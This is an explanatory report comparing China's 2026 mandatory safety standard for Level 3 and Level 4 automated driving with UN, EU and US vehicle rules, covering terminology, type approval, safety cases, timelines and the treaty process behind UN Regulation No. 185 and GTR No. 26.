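# China's 2026 safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving compared with UN, EU and US rules

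## What do these rules regulate, and what do their main terms mean?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle while the system is active. Some drive taxis with nobody at the wheel. Others drive a private car on a motorway and then return control to the person in the driver's seat. Governments regulate both mainly as products, through the same kind of law that covers brakes and seat belts.

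On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments negotiate common vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. That label is slightly loose, since the texts also cover systems that hand control back to a person. On 30 July China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving. The European Union has had rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, while the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures at the federal level.

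### The automation levels

SAE J3016, a document from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. China's scale, GB/T 40429-2021, is broadly similar. The levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives, so a hesitant Level 4 shuttle ranks above a very smooth Level 2 car.

At Level 0 the person does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system with both, while the person supervises. A Level 3 system drives under set conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 system also drives only under set conditions, but it reaches a safe state without needing a person to take over. A Level 5 system would have no such limits. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so the same model may offer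 Level 2 in town and Level 3 on the motorway.

### A motorway trip at Level 3

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the older UN rule on automated lane keeping, covers systems that a driver can activate on motorways and other roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

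From that moment the system performs what the rules call the dynamic driving task. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) divided this task into steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. The task does not include choosing the destination. The 2022 text sorted these functions by timescale, with milliseconds for a steering correction and seconds for a decision to overtake. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced those definitions with wording closer to the UN's.

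The system may do all this only within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances its maker designed it for. The commuter is now the fallback user, the person who must resume driving when the system signals. A fallback user might be allowed to read messages on the car's built-in screen, but cannot climb into the back seat.

Some kilometres later, the commuter's exit approaches. Under Regulation No. 157, this is a planned event because it is known in advance. Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load fallen from a lorry are unplanned events. Both kinds trigger a takeover request, which signals that the fallback user must resume driving. As soon as the request begins, the car must shut off whatever the commuter was watching or reading on its built-in screen. The commuter becomes the driver again after taking the wheel.

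If the commuter has fallen asleep, the system carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, because it cannot just switch itself off at motorway speed. In this manoeuvre, the system itself acts to bring the vehicle to a safer state, usually a stop. Under Regulation No. 157, a severe failure of the system or the vehicle can also trigger this manoeuvre.

### A trip in a driverless taxi

A passenger orders a taxi in a city district and sits in the back, with nobody in the front seats. The operating conditions might be a mapped part of the city, in daylight and dry weather. Choosing the destination does not make the passenger a driver, and there is no fallback user to take over.

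If thick fog comes down or a sensor fails, the system has to end the drive by itself. EU law calls the result a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for guidance on the new UN texts in which the end state is a full stop with the parking brake on. The vehicle could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway, or in the nearest parking space. Stops in a live lane and in a parking space can therefore both count as a minimal risk condition, although they carry very different risks.

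Smaller problems need not end the trip. If a delivery van blocks the street, the taxi may use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere provides information or advice while the system keeps driving. The EU's "remote intervention operator", for example, may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but may not drive the vehicle.

EU law also allows "dual mode" vehicles, which have a driver's seat and can run either manually or fully automatically. They may switch modes only at a standstill, so the EU's driverless rules avoid the hardest moment of the commuter's trip, when a distracted person takes over a moving car.

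### Why Level 2 is different

A Level 2 car can look identical to an automated one from outside, because it steers, keeps its distance and may change lanes, but the person in the driver's seat is driving the whole time. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers these assistance systems, requires the driver to watch the road and the system at all times, and leaves responsibility with the driver even when the system starts a manoeuvre.

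To guard against drivers who trust the system too much, the regulation also requires the car to check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both. The car must warn an inattentive driver and bring itself to a complete stop if the driver does not react. A system is therefore not Level 3 just because it can stop the car without help. A Level 2 driver who triggers that stop has neglected a duty to supervise, whereas a Level 3 user has no such duty until the system requests a takeover or something has plainly gone wrong with the car.

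China also regulates driver assistance separately from automated driving. Its mandatory standard for Level 2 systems applies from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

### Approval before sale, or checks after it

Type approval is one of two main ways a state can control vehicle safety. An authority must approve a vehicle design before vehicles of that design may be sold. Under Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer applies with a description of the system and supporting documents. It also submits a representative vehicle to a technical service, the body that runs the approval tests. If the design passes, the authority grants an approval number, and every vehicle of that type carries a mark with the letter E and the approving country's number inside a circle. Other countries that apply the same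 regulation recognise the approval.

The United States uses self-certification. The manufacturer itself declares that a vehicle meets the standards, attaches a label saying so and sells it. After vehicles go on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety agency, tests some of them, investigates defects and can order recalls.

China uses an approval system, in which a manufacturer applies for permission to produce a vehicle. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory national standard. Mandatory standards have the prefix GB, and recommended ones have the prefix GB/T. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, explains this distinction, but its compiler used language models and warns readers to check the official texts.

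Automated driving strains both methods, because no test track can reproduce everything a car will meet in traffic. The new UN texts respond by shifting weight from tests to evidence about the manufacturer's work. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that they rely less on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. They lean instead on three things:

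- a safety management system, the company's documented processes for finding and controlling risk from design to the end of use;
- a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use;
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road.

This fits type approval fairly well, since an official can read a safety case and refuse the design. When a manufacturer certifies its own cars, no official reviews the safety case before sale unless another law requires it. The car industry's representative said at the same session that the texts bridge the different certification regimes. That may prove right, but in January NHTSA was still asking the public, in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), whether the draft conflicted with existing US standards.

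### Building a vehicle and using it on the road

All the instruments above govern how a manufacturer builds a vehicle and shows that it is safe. Traffic law covers whether the owner may switch the system on in a given street, who pays a speeding fine and who needs a licence. Regulation No. 157 leaves rules on driver behaviour to each country, and the European Commission's 2022 regulation leaves it to the member states to regulate how driverless vehicles are used on their roads.

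China has not finished its rules for using automated driving on public roads. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading in August 2026, would let the user of a registered vehicle activate automated driving within the system's operating conditions. It would also make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the system is active. Until such a law passes, meeting GB 44721-2026 does not by itself give a car a general right to drive itself on public roads.

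In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. States differ on who counts as the operator of a vehicle that is driving itself. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary, Texas treats the active system as the operator. California gives that role to the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, to whoever caused the system to engage.

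### The instruments

GB 44721-2026 applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles from 1 July 2027 but does not cover automated parking, as Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported. It replaces a voluntary 2024 standard.

There are three UN texts. Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, both from June 2026, cover automated driving systems in general. They have similar technical content but different legal effects. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty built on type approval, and a United Nations (2026) notice gives that treaty's parties six months from 30 July 2026 to object to it. GTR No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members, including the United States, are expected to start work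 on bringing it into their own law.

In the EU, Regulation 2018/858 sets up type approval for all new vehicles and incorporates UN regulations into it. Regulation 2019/2144 lists the safety features that vehicles need, including those specific to automated vehicles. Regulation 2022/1426 sets detailed requirements for the automated driving systems of "fully automated" vehicles, the EU's term for those that need no driver supervision. It refers to UN Regulation No. 157 for vehicles that still need a driver ready to take over.

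US federal vehicle safety law is based on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Under this act, NHTSA orders recalls and issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the binding standards for vehicle equipment and performance.

### Different words for the same thing

The regimes share the term "dynamic driving task" but few others. The Chinese terms below for the operating conditions and the takeover request come from the English extract in Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), the older, voluntary standard. The American column uses terms from SAE J3016, which is an engineering document, not a federal law.

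| Plain term | China | UN Regulation No. 157 | UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | United States (SAE J3016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | automated driving system | automated lane keeping system (one kind) | automated driving system | automated driving system | automated driving system |
| Operating conditions | operational design conditions | operational design domain | operational design domain | operational design domain | operational design domain |
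| Fallback user | fallback user | driver | fallback user | none | fallback-ready user |
| Takeover request | intervention request | transition demand | a form of "fallback response" | none | request to intervene |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | minimal risk manoeuvre | minimum risk manoeuvre | fallback to a mitigated risk condition | minimal risk manoeuvre | fallback to a minimal risk condition |

Some of these differences are only in wording, but others change who or what a rule covers. China's term "conditions" is broader than "domain" because GB/T 40429-2021 includes the state of the vehicle and its users as well as the road and the weather. It also allows the fallback user to be outside the vehicle. GB 44721-2026 places the fallback user inside the vehicle, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, and the new UN texts do the same.

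"Driver" is the term most likely to mislead because its meaning varies between rules. In Regulation No. 157, it means the person in the driver's seat, even while the system is driving. In GTR No. 26, it means only a human who is currently performing at least part of the driving task, so a person stops being the driver when the system takes over and becomes the driver again when they resume driving. The US federal standards define the driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control, so a car without a steering wheel has no driver under that definition. In 2016, in response to a question from Google about such a design, NHTSA said it would treat the self-driving system as that vehicle's driver.

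## What does China's new standard contain, and how did it come about?

GB 44721-2026 replaces GB/T 44721-2024, a voluntary standard that set general technical requirements for automated driving systems. The scope of the older standard, as given in the extract from Code of China, includes overall requirements, the driving task, what happens when the system can no longer perform that task, and communication with the user, but not the manufacturer's own safety processes.

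According to 葛 and 肖 (2026), in *自动驾驶首部强标落地*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, the voluntary 2024 text served as the technical reference for Level 3 road tests around the country and for the approval of the first Level 3 models. China conditionally approved two such models in 2025. Changan's SL03 may use its Level 3 function only on specified stretches of road in Chongqing, and the Arcfox Alpha S only on specified stretches in Beijing. Level 3 cars could therefore be approved before any mandatory standard existed, but no common threshold bound every manufacturer.

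### From draft to final text

In 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which approves vehicle models for production, had the national automotive standards committee start work on a mandatory version. According to *自动驾驶新国标将于何时强制实施，留给企业多少准备时间？*, by the car blog 汽车显微镜 (2026), the consultation draft is dated 12 February 2026 and the comment period ended on 13 April. On 16 June, MIIT announced an approval draft, the near-final version that goes up for sign-off. 新华社's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026) reported that the public could comment on it from 17 to 24 June. The World Forum adopted the new UN texts on 24 June, the day that comment period ended.

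The June draft made 18 main technical changes to the 2024 version, according to 每日新闻摘录's *自动驾驶新国标公示,要求系统应达到“合格驾驶人”水平* (2026), which carried a Beijing News report. In the title, "safety requirements" replaced "general technical requirements", the first revision listed in Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026).

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration approved and issued the standard on 30 July. MIIT announced it on 4 August in a statement that the legal news site 法治网 carried in full in *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The text appeared on the national standards platform on 31 August, according to 电子技术应用ChinaAET's *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标！* (2026). TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) followed a day later.

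For about a month, the standard was official but its text was not public, so journalists relied on the drafts. Some earlier accounts were premature. IGARR's *China* (2026) announced in March that China had published a new GB standard, when only the consultation draft existed. The same notice lists "maintenance requirements", apparently a translation of the Chinese term for the manufacturer's safety-assurance duties rather than a reference to servicing the car.

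### Why MIIT wanted a binding rule

In an August statement in 法治网, MIIT presented the standard as a response to the needs of a growing industry. It cited fast technical progress, wider road testing and the two approvals of 2025, but did not name any crash.

The trade-press article *强制国标落地，高阶自动驾驶驶入规范化发展新阶段* (沐梓, 2026) gives less flattering reasons for the standard. More than 70% of passenger cars in China have Level 2 assistance, and sellers promote it with unofficial labels such as "L2+" and "L2++" (汽车显微镜 also reports "L2.9999"), which lead some buyers to think that the car drives itself. Chinese streets also mix cars with many bicycles and other non-motor vehicles, often on worn road markings. Until now, manufacturers have largely vouched for their own advanced systems, and after a crash there was no authoritative technical benchmark for what the system should have been able to handle.

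Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of a passenger-car industry association, said the standard would curb the practice of using consumers as test samples, according to 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026).

GB 44721-2026 addresses the complaint about marketing only indirectly. A car sold as "L2++" is still a Level 2 car, so China's separate standard for driver assistance governs it. But the new standard sets out what a manufacturer must prove before it can sell a car as Level 3, which makes it harder to use vague labels like "L2++" to suggest that a car is nearly Level 3.

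### What makes it binding

The new standard has the GB prefix, which means it is compulsory under China's Standardization Law. The state only encourages companies to adopt recommended standards, which have the prefix GB/T. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* explains that a recommended standard may not set technical requirements below those of a mandatory one.

A recommended standard can gain legal weight when a permit or regulation relies on it, and GB 44721-2026 relies on several. Independent test bodies are to check each system using the methods in GB/T 41798 for track tests, GB/T 44719 for road tests and GB/T 47025 for simulation. All three are formally recommendations, but a manufacturer that needs the test result to sell its car cannot treat them as optional.

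MIIT's power over manufacturers comes from product approval. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, predicts that MIIT will enforce the standard during product approval. In its statement, MIIT promises to tighten control of this process for intelligent and connected vehicles. Other mandatory standards on cybersecurity, software updates and driving data recorders apply alongside the new one.

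Regulators continue their scrutiny after approval. On 27 August 2026, MIIT and three other agencies began a one-year campaign on vehicle quality. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the campaign's targets include whether companies have adequately tested their automated-driving functions and whether their marketing matches what the product can do.

The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would also require an automated vehicle to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules when its maker or importer applies for permission. A separate draft mandatory standard, which went out for public consultation on 3 September, sets out the test methods. If both are adopted in their present form, a manufacturer will have to show that its system is safe under GB 44721-2026 and, separately, that it obeys traffic rules.

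The standard does not decide who pays after a crash, although at least one expert has said it does. Ji Xuehong, who heads an automotive research centre at North China University of Technology, told 经济参考报 that it makes the manufacturer responsible for accidents the vehicle causes within the system's operating range. He said responsibility passes to the driver if they have not taken over within ten seconds of a request. MIIT's summary of the standard contains no such rule. In guidance on 7 September, the Supreme People's Court instead directed judges to settle compensation under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. A court might still use the standard as evidence of what a sound system should do.

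### When manufacturers must comply

The June approval draft set 1 July 2027 as the effective date. Vehicle types newly submitted for approval would have to comply from that date, and types already approved would have to comply from the thirteenth month, counting from that date.

The thirteenth month in that clause begins on **1 July 2028**, counting July 2027 as the first month and June 2028 as the twelfth. The Beijing News report of the draft, carried by 每日新闻摘录, also calls this a one-year transition. 汽车显微镜 wrongly gives 1 August 2028, and SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* refers to a 13-month grace period, which would lead to the same wrong date.

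MIIT's August statement includes only the 2027 date. The 2028 date comes from the draft and applies if the issued text kept the same wording.

Under that wording, a company with a nearly finished model would have a reason to get it approved quickly. A type approved in June 2027 could stay on sale for another year without meeting the standard, while a rival that applied a few weeks later would have to comply from the start.

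### What the system must do

The general technical requirements apply to both Level 3 and Level 4 and cover the driving task, human-machine interaction and user notification. MIIT describes the overall safety standard as that of a competent and attentive human driver, with no unreasonable risk to users or others on the road.

The June draft made this more specific, as 每日新闻摘录 reported. The system had to anticipate risks around it, adjust its speed to them and keep a suitable distance from other road users. It also had to deal sensibly with areas it could not fully see, such as the space behind a parked lorry.

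The same draft set minimum abilities. A Level 3 system had to keep to a lane, change lanes and cross junctions other than roundabouts. That is a strange demand to make of a system that works only on motorways, so the news report may have run together separate rules for different roads. A Level 4 system could qualify with either of two sets of abilities:

- keeping to a lane, changing lanes, and moving partly or wholly into the next lane to pass an obstacle;
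- all of these, plus crossing junctions other than roundabouts, reversing and making U-turns.

The shorter set would suit a lorry on a motorway, and the longer one a taxi in a city.

The rules on human-machine interaction are meant to make clear to the person in the car who is driving. Switching the system on and off must be safe, and the car must show whether the system is ready, is active or has switched off. The June draft added a dedicated control for switching it on and off. It also required a warning if the car detected a collision while driving itself, lasting until the system had fully switched off or the user had acknowledged the warning. Alerts had to be noticeable and unambiguous, combining light, sound and touch where necessary.

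Before a trip, manufacturers must explain to users the system's level of automation, its abilities and limits, how it controls the car and when the user's role changes. In its statement, MIIT mentions company websites and in-car displays as channels for this information, besides the owner's manual. The June draft also required manufacturers to explain how the system would act when it could not avoid a collision. That clause would oblige them to make public a choice they might prefer to keep private.

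### What the company must do

The 2024 standard was mainly about the vehicle. The new one also examines the organisation that builds it.

MIIT divides the required safety management system into safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety improvement. In an interview with 葛 and 肖, Gu Gongyao, a vice-president of the driving-software company Momenta, counted seven areas because Gu listed the management of development, production and deployed vehicles separately. The article also mentions over-the-air software updates, the handling of accidents after sale and supplier risks, and reports that regulators may periodically check whether a company follows its own procedures.

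Companies must also run their own simulations, track tests and road tests during development, and have the facilities to do so. The official inspection is additional and has three parts: a review of the company's safety processes, a review of its safety case, and confirmation tests by an outside body.

The safety case is the largest novelty. 葛 and 肖 call it the biggest difference from the Level 2 standard that China issued in June. The consultation draft devoted a 17-page annex to what it should contain, including:

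- what the system does and the conditions for switching it on and off;
- its hardware and software, and their links to the vehicle's other systems;
- the risks that the company has identified, and how it has reduced them or why it accepts them;
- a summary of the hazard analysis;
- the criteria that the company used to judge whether the system was ready.

A company would have to justify its choice of tests as well as supply the results. If its safety case claimed that the car copes with a vehicle cutting in ahead of it, for example, the company would need to argue why its tests cover the ways in which this happens. The business reporter 刘 (2026) explains in *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批* that the June draft also required the company to check that its simulations agreed with tests of real vehicles, since a simulated car that brakes better than the real one could make a weak system look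 safe.

The standard also needs a rule for deciding when two vehicles count as the same type. The criteria in the June draft included the system's software, sensing equipment, driving functions, operating conditions and strategy for reaching a safer state. This rule matters more for automated driving than for brakes, because manufacturers keep changing the software of cars they have already sold. An update that greatly widened the operating conditions, for example, could take the car outside the type that MIIT approved. With almost every release, manufacturers will have to judge whether the changes are large enough to have that effect.

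### What applies only to Level 3 or Level 4

For Level 3, the standard adds rules on monitoring whether the person in the driver's seat can take over. Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard and is chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, described them in 新华社's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026) after the standard was issued. The car must check that the person is in the seat and wearing a seat belt. At least once every 30 seconds, it must also judge the person's condition from at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head.

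The standard also sets requirements for Level 3 systems on motorways and urban expressways. Ge (葛) and Xiao (肖) list these among the chapters that the 2024 standard lacked. Level 3 is likely to spread first on these roads, and Ji told them that some manufacturers might begin commercial sales with systems for use there.

The Level 4 requirements cover the driving task, remote assistance and human-machine interaction, according to 电子技术应用ChinaAET. In the June draft, a Level 4 system could receive remote assistance but had to keep performing the whole driving task itself. The requirements are also stricter for Level 4 when a trip cannot continue. Sun said a Level 3 car should aim to stop at the roadside and a Level 4 vehicle in a safe area, both out of the way of traffic.

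### How close it is to the UN texts

China helped to write the UN's GTR No. 26, so some similarity between that text and the Chinese standard is to be expected. MIIT describes the UN text as China-led, while SESEC names the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan as co-leaders.

China's standard most resembles the UN text in the parts that are new since 2024, especially the safety management system and the safety case. A manufacturer that prepares a safety case for a country applying the UN text should be able to reuse much of the work in China.

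It is hard to say how much of GTR No. 26 the standard covers. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports MIIT as saying that it "fully covers" the core technical requirements. The statement of 4 August says only that the core requirements remain consistent with the international rules, which could be true even if the standard omits something the UN text requires. A manufacturer would therefore be unwise to assume that a system that passes in China meets every UN requirement.

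The June draft also referred to UN Regulation No. 157, and the Level 3 monitoring rules show its influence. Both check the driver's presence and seat belt, and both call for at least two signs of driver availability within 30 seconds. The Chinese rules seem to extend the UN method, which was written for automated lane keeping, to Level 3 systems more generally.

According to MIIT, the Chinese standard goes beyond the UN text in three ways: it distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 in more detail, covers informing and training users more fully, and includes a uniform set of test scenarios. Sun gives the example of an encounter with an electric bicycle, a scenario relevant to Chinese streets.

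The scenarios are probably the most important of these additions. The UN drafters moved away from fixed tests, but China has adopted the safety case and kept a standard set of tests alongside it. The tests let inspectors compare manufacturers and make it harder for a manufacturer to hide a poor system behind a well-written safety case. A familiar drawback is that companies may tune their systems to the scenarios they know are coming.

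The additions mean more work for foreign manufacturers. In June SESEC warned that local requirements and a tight timetable could raise compliance costs and delay sales, although the shared UN basis should make compliance less complex. After the standard was issued, SESEC advised European companies to identify specific differences from the international rules and estimate the cost of each. Chinese companies will face higher costs too. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal think tank, told 刘 that backup systems, more powerful chips and safety cases would all add to costs, though larger production runs should later spread those costs over more vehicles. Cui expects smaller carmakers that buy most of their driving technology from suppliers to face the most pressure.

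Sun also hopes that the standard will help Chinese exporters and lead to mutual recognition of technical results. Similar wording makes such recognition easier to negotiate but does not create it. The wording may also become less similar. In November 2026 China, the EU, the US and four other governments proposed starting work on amendments to GTR No. 26 and Regulation No. 185, with the final round of drafts due by January 2029. China would then have to revise its own standard to keep it aligned.

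### Does it require lidar?

The approval draft does not require lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, according to 汽车显微镜. The draft refers throughout to "sensors" and sets performance targets without naming a device. For that reason, 汽车显微镜 in June called it a rumour that every Level 4 vehicle would need lidar and every Level 3 car would need backup radar, a claim that had spread during the drafting.

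Cui told 经济参考报 that the standard does not require manufacturers to use any particular sensor technology. This comment is stronger evidence than the blog because Cui made it after the standard was issued. The blog is not an ideal source, since it misstates the length of the transition period and seems to mix in rules for Level 2 cars.

According to the blog, the draft did specify how far the system must be able to sense. The required range was 9 metres to each side of the car's centre line, or about two lanes, and between 50 and 130 metres ahead, rising with speed. Behind the car, it had to cover at least the distance a following vehicle travels in one second. Manufacturers may find lidar the easiest way to achieve these ranges, but they are free to use cameras and radar if those can achieve them too.

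## When do the UN and EU rules bind a manufacturer?

China's standard binds manufacturers through Chinese law alone. The UN's World Forum writes vehicle rules under two treaties but has no power over manufacturers, so the governments that belong to each treaty decide how to act on its rules. In the EU, European law must also accommodate a UN text before manufacturers can fully use it.

### The two treaties

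The older treaty, the 1958 Agreement, lets a country that applies a UN Regulation approve vehicles, systems or parts under it, and requires every other country that applies the same Regulation to accept those approvals. Suppose a British authority approves an automated driving system under Regulation No. 185. If Japan applies the Regulation too, it must treat the system as meeting Japan's own technical rules on the subject and cannot repeat the assessment before allowing the sale. If the cars later don't match the approved design, Japan takes the matter up with the British authority and may ban them until the manufacturer fixes the problem.

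A country that joins the 1958 Agreement does not have to apply every UN Regulation. If it declines to apply one, it need not accept approvals granted under that Regulation. Australia belongs to the Agreement but issues no type approvals, as its representative noted in the January 2026 session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The 1998 Agreement establishes global technical regulations (GTRs), which are model rules for governments to write into their own law. A GTR binds a manufacturer only in countries that have done this, whether their law relies on type approval or self-certification. The agreement does not provide for approvals or mutual recognition.

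A government that votes for a GTR does not have to adopt it, but Article 7 of the 1998 Agreement requires the government to put the text through its normal process for making vehicle rules and try to reach a decision quickly. If it has not decided within a year, it must report on its progress, and again each year after that. If it decides against adoption, it notifies the UN.

The EU, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both the 1958 and 1998 Agreements, while China and the United States belong only to the 1998 Agreement. The EU joined the 1958 Agreement in 1998 and the 1998 Agreement in 2000, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). Chinese and American companies can still benefit from mutual recognition, but they have to apply for approval in a country that uses the Regulation.

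### How the twin texts came about

The June 2026 texts took about ten years to develop. Canada's representative said the work began in groups on intelligent transport and automatic steering, then continued in two later groups, one on what automated vehicles should be able to do and one on how to check it. A single drafting group with six co-chairs then wrote both texts. In its last two years, it held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

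Besides the shared technical requirements, the Regulation needs provisions on how to apply for type approval and how an authority grants it. These provisions would have little relevance in a country without type approval.

In late January 2026, the World Forum's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) agreed the drafts. A March note from the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), reported this as the approval of a global technical regulation (GTR), but GRVA could only forward the drafts to the World Forum. In March, some passages were still in square brackets, which mark unsettled wording. In May, the experts noticed that the drafting group had left out changes already agreed in a working paper, and they revised the documents. GlobalAutoRegs records that the final revisions changed the requirements on fallback and data recording, as well as tidying the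 numbering.

On 24 June, two committees voted, one for each treaty. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in the vote on Regulation No. 185, which was unanimous, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

The 1998 Agreement requires consensus among those voting. The session report lists 12 parties in favour of GTR No. 26, including China, the EU, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, though AFP counted 13. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, which did not block the regulation but means they have no duty to start the process of adopting it into domestic law.

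### When Regulation No. 185 takes effect

The GTR went into the UN's Global Registry on the day of the vote, and governments could start their domestic work at once. Regulation No. 185 must first go through a six-month objection period, which began on 30 July 2026. Under the United Nations notice, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. If adopted, it enters into force the same day, which should be **about 30 January 2027**.

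François Guichard, the secretary of GRVA, told AFP that he also expected the date to be January 2027 and that a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks". UN News gave a much earlier date, roughly one month after the vote, which cannot be right for Regulation No. 185.

It would take thirteen objections to stop the Regulation for everyone. With fewer, only the countries that object are exempt. A country can also agree to the text but notify the UN that it will not apply it from the first day, in which case the Regulation enters into force for all the other parties. A block looks unlikely after the unanimous vote in June, but the list of countries that apply the Regulation from the start will not be final until the period ends.

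An approval under Regulation No. 185 covers only the automated driving system. The brakes, steering and lights have their own rules, many of which were written for vehicles with a person sitting at the controls. AFP's report that a vehicle produced in one of these countries can be sold in the others "without further controls" is therefore too broad for a complete car.

The World Forum dealt with this at the same session. France's representative had presented 93 proposals for adapting older regulations to automated vehicles, and the Forum adopted amendments to roughly 90 UN Regulations. Some of the amendments accommodate vehicles without manual controls. Without these changes, a manufacturer might have obtained approval for its driving system but not for the rest of the car, because the car had no steering wheel.

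### Trusting another country's judgement

Mutual recognition is easiest when an approval is based on a measurement. If one laboratory finds that a car stops within the permitted distance, another can repeat the test and should get much the same result. An approval under Regulation No. 185 is based largely on a safety case, and two competent authorities could disagree about whether the evidence in the same safety case is good enough.

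In January 2026, Switzerland's representative asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to the authority that receives an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. So a country must accept a foreign approval even if its own authority lacks the skills to assess the system.

A guidance and interpretation document is supposed to make those verdicts more alike. It explains to manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies what both texts require and what kind of evidence would meet those requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the May 2026 draft contains explanations and examples but no new obligations. An authority could therefore not refuse an approval merely because the manufacturer departed from the guidance. Most manufacturers will probably still follow it, since that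 should be the quickest way to satisfy the official reading their safety case.

The guidance will come slightly late, so the first manufacturers to apply under Regulation No. 185 may have to work from a draft. At GRVA's May session, some countries wanted to finish it early, while others thought changing the timetable could jeopardise their national consultations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that GRVA sent a revised version to the World Forum in September for consideration in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027.

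### The second phase

At the June session, Japan's representative confirmed that the drafting group's mandate would run for three more years. In the second phase, proposed in November, the group would review the existing provisions, draft new ones and maintain the guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the request outlines at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts a year later. The organisers planned the first meeting for December in The Hague.

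The drafting group's lists from May 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), indicate what may change. They include a review of the mutual recognition provisions, the thresholds for system updates, and the practicalities of monitoring vehicles already on the road. Mutual recognition matters most to manufacturers, because any new condition on it would weaken the Regulation's main advantage over the GTR.

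Another open question is whether animals should count as "other road users". An expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding them to the definition. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether adding animals would mean a car had to respond to insects. The experts put off the question until after the vote.

None of this changes what a manufacturer must do in 2027. Amendments to the Regulation go through the same six-month objection period as the original, and amendments to the GTR must go through national lawmaking again. The 2026 texts are expected to enter into force a year after GRVA agreed on them. At that pace, a final draft that reaches GRVA in January 2029 would not bind anyone before early 2030.

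### The earlier rule for Level 3

Regulation No. 157 already sets binding rules for Level 3 systems on motorways. The World Forum adopted it in June 2020 and amended it two years later to raise the maximum speed and allow the system to change lanes by itself. The amendments took effect in January 2023.

Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) granted the first approval under Regulation No. 157 in December 2021, less than a year after the rule took effect, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. The first approval under a broader rule that relies on safety cases could easily take longer, even for the manufacturers Guichard described as ready to start.

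The new Regulation has not replaced Regulation No. 157, so a manufacturer with an automated lane keeping system can still use that older, narrower rule. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists a further supplement to Regulation No. 157 among the texts up for a vote in June 2026.

### From a UN text to an EU approval

EU member states settle the EU's position in the Council before it votes in the World Forum. On 1 June 2026 the Commission recommended voting for both automated driving texts, arguing that common rules would help European manufacturers compete and keep the internal market from fragmenting. Once a UN Regulation is in force, its publication in the EU's Official Journal completes its transposition into EU law.

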